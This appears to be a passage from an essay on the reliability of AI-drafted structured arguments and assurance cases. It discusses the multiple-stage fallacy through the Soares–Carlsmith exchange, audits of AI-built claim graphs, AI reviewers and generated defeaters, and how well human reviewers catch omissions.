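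Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for such errors. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded. They forget there may be other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 1, so a writer can push any estimate toward zero by adding stages.

Failing to update can have a large effect when the stages share a cause. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a candidate is an unusually good campaigner, who passes each of six stages with probability 0.95. Any other candidate passes each with probability 0.4. Before the race, the chance of passing any one stage is 54%, and multiplying that figure across six stages gives 2.4%. But the chance of passing all six is 18.7%, because someone who has passed the early stages is probably a good campaigner. After three passes, for example, the chance of passing the fourth stage is 85%.

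Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, applies this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which multiplies to about 1.5% over six steps and 12.5% over three, whatever the question is. Soares's own quick estimates also varied with the number of premises, giving a 77% chance of catastrophe with Carlsmith's three premises and 69% with the six.

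Soares then reverses the argument by supposing that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone might cautiously assign these conditions 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival, compared with about 95% from Carlsmith's premises. The numbers for each step look equally modest in both arguments, so the answer depends heavily on which outcome the author describes as requiring several conditions.

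Carlsmith's replies accept some of this. Carlsmith was already considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage may be well on the way to losing control altogether. But some conclusions do require several things to happen, and then multiplying is appropriate, as when estimating the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Carlsmith thinks an argument should have as many steps as the subject requires, and that a common cause should become a premise of its own. The survival argument also leaves out some routes to survival, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare.

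The report also points out that merging steps can hide requirements. In a related Facebook discussion, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters split questions into stages all the time. TFD, in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, notes an opposite bias, in which an author can push an estimate up by listing many alternative routes to an outcome and overrating each one.

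The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust a product of separately guessed numbers, but not to avoid splitting questions. It applies with some force to AI drafts, because a model that gives every claim about 0.9 will get 0.73 from three claims, 0.53 from six and 0.28 from twelve. Graydon and Holloway showed, by relabeling hazards, that other rules can be just as sensitive to the number of parts. The bridge owner could ask the AI, in separate conversations, to split the same conclusion into three claims and into eight, and then to argue that the bridge will stay within its limit. The probabilities of the conclusion and its opposite should add up to 100%, so if the AI gives them 5% and 22.5%, at least one of the two arguments is missing something.

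### An audit of 300 AI-built arguments

King and colleagues checked how well language models split claims into subclaims. They sampled 300 of the graphs that their system uses to estimate confidence in an agent's work, half built by GPT-5.6 Sol and half by Qwen-3.8 27B. Three models then judged whether the subclaims together guaranteed the claim above them, whether that claim needed each subclaim, and whether any two subclaims implied or contradicted each other. They also judged whether a general claim kept its meaning when the model that built the graph restated it for the specific task.

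The table gives the average share of checks that a graph passed. Each cell lists the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen-3.8 27B and Gemini 3.6 Flash, in that order:

| Check | GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs | Qwen's graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Subclaims are sufficient, software repair | 98%, 92%, 99% | 79%, 67%, 82% |
| Subclaims are sufficient, long tasks | 90%, 85%, 92% | 75%, 68%, 79% |
| Each subclaim is necessary, office tasks | 77%, 65%, 80% | 59%, 42%, 64% |
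| Restatement keeps the meaning, office tasks | 65%, 37%, 74% | 30%, 14%, 48% |
| Subclaims don't overlap, software repair | 82%, 88%, 81% | 87%, 91%, 83% |
| Subclaims don't overlap, office tasks | 95%, 96%, 93% | 96%, 97%, 96% |
| Subclaims don't overlap, long tasks | 84%, 86%, 81% | 82%, 81%, 77% |

A whole graph is less likely to be complete than a single split, because one incomplete split breaks the argument. If each split has a 79% chance of covering the claim above it and the failures are independent, a graph with four splits has only a 39% chance of being complete.

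A missing subclaim makes the product of the confidences too high, while an unnecessary one makes it too low. A restatement that changes the meaning can do either, because the model then scores a claim the argument didn't need. Qwen's graphs had more of all these faults than GPT-5.6 Sol's but gave better calibrated results, so good calibration doesn't show that the arguments are sound. Overlap between subclaims doesn't clearly explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol's overlapped slightly more on software and office tasks but slightly less on the long tasks.

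All three judges preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's graphs on sufficiency, necessity and restatement, which makes that ranking fairly believable. The absolute figures are less believable, since one judge passed 37% of GPT-5.6 Sol's restatements on office tasks and another passed 74%. Two of the judges had also built the graphs, but Qwen was usually the harshest judge, even of its own graphs, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. However, a requirement that all the models missed would be absent from both the graph and the judges' objections to it.

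King and colleagues also defined success for each field in their prompts, so the models started with most of the first split already done. A repair, for example, succeeds if it meets every requirement in the bug report and breaks nothing else. Nobody can give an AI writing a bridge report an equally complete list of what could make that bridge unsafe, so 98% is probably too optimistic for an open-ended analysis.

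### An omission that left a trace

For the successful office task that received a confidence of only 0.08, the graph recorded that the system had rejected the agent's first attempt but omitted the agent's correction. The claim about following company policy therefore scored 0.10.

The system probably made this worse by cutting the record off after the last step cited in the evidence for a claim, which it does to keep the text short. King and colleagues note that the scoring model can't recover evidence that an earlier stage left out. If the rejection was the last step cited for the policy claim, the scorer never received the correction.

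A user can find this mistake quite easily. The claims about creating the case and recording the interaction scored 0.95 and 0.93, so the policy claim stands out, and the user can see from its evidence which step to look up. If the policy claim had also scored 0.95, the total would have been about 0.76.

The opposite omission would be much harder to spot. Suppose the agent had broken a rule and never fixed it, and the model had not recorded the violation. The policy claim might then have scored 0.95, and the total would again have been about 0.76. Every claim would look fine, so a user who checks only low scores would check nothing. A graph helps people find errors that produce a surprising score, but an omission often makes the scores less surprising.

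### AI-written assurance cases

Assurance cases have a fixed form, so researchers can compare an AI's version with one that engineers wrote for the same system. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, did this using two earlier collections of cases written by GPT-4o, an older model. They paired each claim or piece of evidence in the human case with its closest match in the AI's case, then compared the links in the two cases.

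The AI seemed to cover most of the same content but connect it differently. In one collection, 99% of the human elements had a match, but the links scored only 0.18 on F1, which falls when links are missing or wrong. In the other, 75% had a match and the links scored 0.50. In the bridge example, a draft with this problem might include the sensor log, the growth rate and the projection, but attach the log to the wrong claim.

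This is only modest evidence that models are worse at structure than at content. The comparison used seven human cases. GPT-4o first wrote only the elements, and Ikhwantri and Marijan later had it add the links. Their matching formula also has no minimum similarity, and the average similarity was 0.04 to 0.11, where 1 means identical. Some "matches" may therefore have had little in common, which would exaggerate the shared content and make the links look worse. Engineers can also structure the same argument in several valid ways.

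Newer systems look up the evidence. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search a company's documents and write 70 assurance cases meant to show that a wildfire monitoring device meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Of 356 pieces of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a source. The other 49 could be useful warnings because they may mark places where the company has no documentation.

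A citation shows readers where to check a claim but doesn't establish that the source supports it, and Ikhwantri and colleagues say their figure doesn't measure correctness. The 307 citations also point to only 42 different source entries, about seven per entry, so counting citations would greatly overstate the amount of separate evidence.

The same researchers trained a small model to check whether one statement in a case supports another. It was right 88% of the time on records from an outside auditor, but that test had at most 30 pairs of statements. The device's product owner also rated how well the checker's highlighted words explained its verdicts, and the average was 3.06 out of 5. That score doesn't measure whether the 70 cases are convincing. Even a perfect checker of this kind would examine only the links in the draft, so it would miss a hazard that the draft never mentions.

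### AI reviewers and AI-generated doubts

Another model might catch what the drafting model misses. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases that people had written. Three kinds of prompt, four criteria and five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews. All four models are now well behind the best.

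The models gave similar average ratings but disagreed about particular cases. Their agreement on the four criteria ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. An owner who asked a second model would have received little confirmation of the first model's ratings.

In one helpful review of a safety case for a drug pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that nothing supported the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" and suggested test results that could. Two claims in the same case had accidentally been given the label G3, and Gemini reported that both lacked support when only one did. The models also objected to evidence in outside documents they hadn't been given. Such objections would waste the time of engineers who know those documents.

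The reviews were most useful on formal errors, such as duplicate labels. They were unreliable on missing support. Authors can mark an unfinished claim with a small diamond, and the models couldn't consistently identify even these marked claims. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews. Current models would probably find more of the marked gaps, but even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can find gaps the author never noticed, because those have no mark.

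Another approach is to ask directly for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Viger and colleagues had an AI generate 171 of them for two large assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater was that a claim about the collider relied entirely on a single monitoring system and assumed that its warnings always arrive in time. A combination rule can't reveal this kind of missing claim.

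In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025), two safety experts scored how well each defeater described the problem, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. They gave the same score to 42 of the 75 explanations of why the cruise control defeaters mattered, about what chance would produce. Both gave most of these explanations the top score, one to 55 and the other to 50, but often not to the same ones.

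Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, which reached an average F1 of 0.84, and they present it as a way to reduce subjectivity. But the program learns from the experts' judgments, so it can at best reproduce them consistently. A false defeater can still score well if it is specific and reasonable. The scores also don't cover defeaters that the AI failed to generate.

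More generated doubts also mean more decisions for engineers to record. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers often document defeaters poorly, leaving out why someone raised or dismissed them. Without those reasons, a later reviewer can't tell a serious search from a list of easy objections that makes the case look stronger. The paper proposes a standard card for each defeater that records who or what raised it, the assumptions behind it, the part of the system it affects, how engineers dealt with it and what risk remains.

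For an AI draft, such a card could show that the same model wrote the claim, raised the doubt and declared it resolved. Gohar and colleagues applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested whether the cards help reviewers.

### What human reviewers are likely to notice

Most of these researchers want a person to make the final check, but that person may have a great deal to read. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control safety case with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. They also describe a known problem with such cases: reviewers who have to dig for the argument may end up checking the presentation instead of the content. Reviewers usually know less about the system than its developers, which makes omissions harder to notice.

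An AI can easily make an analysis look very well presented. We need experiments to learn whether this leads people to trust bad analysis, and the studies of AI-written arguments described above don't answer that question. None of these research groups gave people an AI-written analysis with known gaps and counted how many gaps the readers found. The available evidence on human readers is less direct.

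Karvetski and Mandel's experiment showed how people interpret words such as "highly likely", but not whether they would act on a claim described that way or check it first. King and colleagues' estimate of the value of better numbers assumes that users accept the agent's work whenever its confidence exceeds their threshold. Real users might ignore the number, or stop reading once they see a high one. A number such as 0.93 could also seem better supported than "very likely", even if the AI produced both in the same way.

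A longer explanation gives readers more to check but also more to be impressed by, so it could make their judgments better or worse. The experiments with language models at least show that more material doesn't always improve a judgment. When King and colleagues had a model build a graph and then give one overall confidence, it ranked a success above a failure 61% of the time. A model that only had a description of the method in its prompt did so 73% of the time. People may react differently, but we can't assume that adding a diagram will help them judge an argument better.

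The BARD experiments found that software for building Bayesian networks helped people solve problems, but those people built their own arguments rather than looking for gaps in someone else's. In Song's experiments with planted errors, the reviewers were AI models. Marcoci and colleagues' students judged other people's reports, but practice didn't make them agree more about the quality of the logic, where a false link would appear.

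The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith is an example of one person reviewing another's structured argument. Their three-premise estimates differ by a factor of 17. Soares's probability was 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first premise, 2.7 times for the second and 4.75 times for the third, so most of the disagreement concerns what happens once dangerous systems are in use. They got as far as discussing whether society would respond to a trillion-dollar accident and whether one would happen at all, which would have taken them much longer if they had exchanged only "5%" and "77%".

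But Soares is an expert who had thought about the question for years and held a strong opposing view. A busy official reading an AI's draft on an unfamiliar subject lacks Soares's knowledge and has no reason to disagree. Carlsmith also acknowledges that most of the people he discusses these risks with, including friends and colleagues, are unusually worried about them, and that this may distort his estimate in ways that are hard to correct.

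A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could take sound analyses, remove a necessary claim from some and add a false link to others, then randomly assign reviewers to read them as prose or as a graph, with or without confidence levels. They would need to count false alarms as well as errors found, because a reviewer who objects to everything will also find every error. They should also test longer and shorter versions with the same errors, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

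### How far human review can repair a draft

Defenders of assurance cases and intelligence tradecraft can say that these approaches never depended on the author being right. They put the reasoning on paper so that someone else can attack it. Whether that is enough depends mainly on how many serious gaps the reviewer finds. Suppose 30% of an AI's drafts have one, and the reviewer approves every sound draft:

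| Share of gaps that the reviewer finds | Approved drafts that still have a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

A reviewer who finds half of the gaps therefore makes approved drafts less likely to be incomplete than unreviewed ones, but about 18% of them still are. A second reviewer who also finds half, independently of the first, would reduce this to 10%. If both reviewers use the same checklist and overlook the same gaps, it stays at 18%. The person who approves the report should ask what share of gaps reviewers find, which an organization could measure by planting gaps in some of its drafts.

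Reviewers probably do best at checking what the draft contains. They can open a cited document, compare two numbers or ask whether one claim follows from another. Disagreement between a person and a model can also show reviewers where to look, although in the grading studies it left at least a quarter of the items for someone else to settle. In Assurance 2.0, the statement that the subclaims cover everything is a claim too, so the reviewer at least knows to question it, but still needs knowledge from outside the draft to judge whether it is true.

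One way to bring in that knowledge is to have the reviewer make a list before reading. Suppose an AI names 12 ways in which the bridge could fail. An engineer who hasn't seen its list names 10, of which 8 are on both. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15

The two lists together contain 14 ways to fail, so about one is missing from both. If only 4 had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 30 and about 12 would be missing. The method assumes the lists are independent and every way to fail is equally easy to think of. Both lists will include the obvious ones, so the true number missing is probably higher. An engineer who reads the AI's list first will tend to repeat it, which makes the estimate useless.

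This should help an assurance case more than an intelligence assessment. An engineer can inspect the bridge's girder and find something that isn't in any document. An intelligence reviewer often has only the reports the AI has already read, and can suggest that a tanker was a fire truck but can't go and check. The reviewer also has to speak up, which the State Department's analyst did not formally do about the 500-ton figure.
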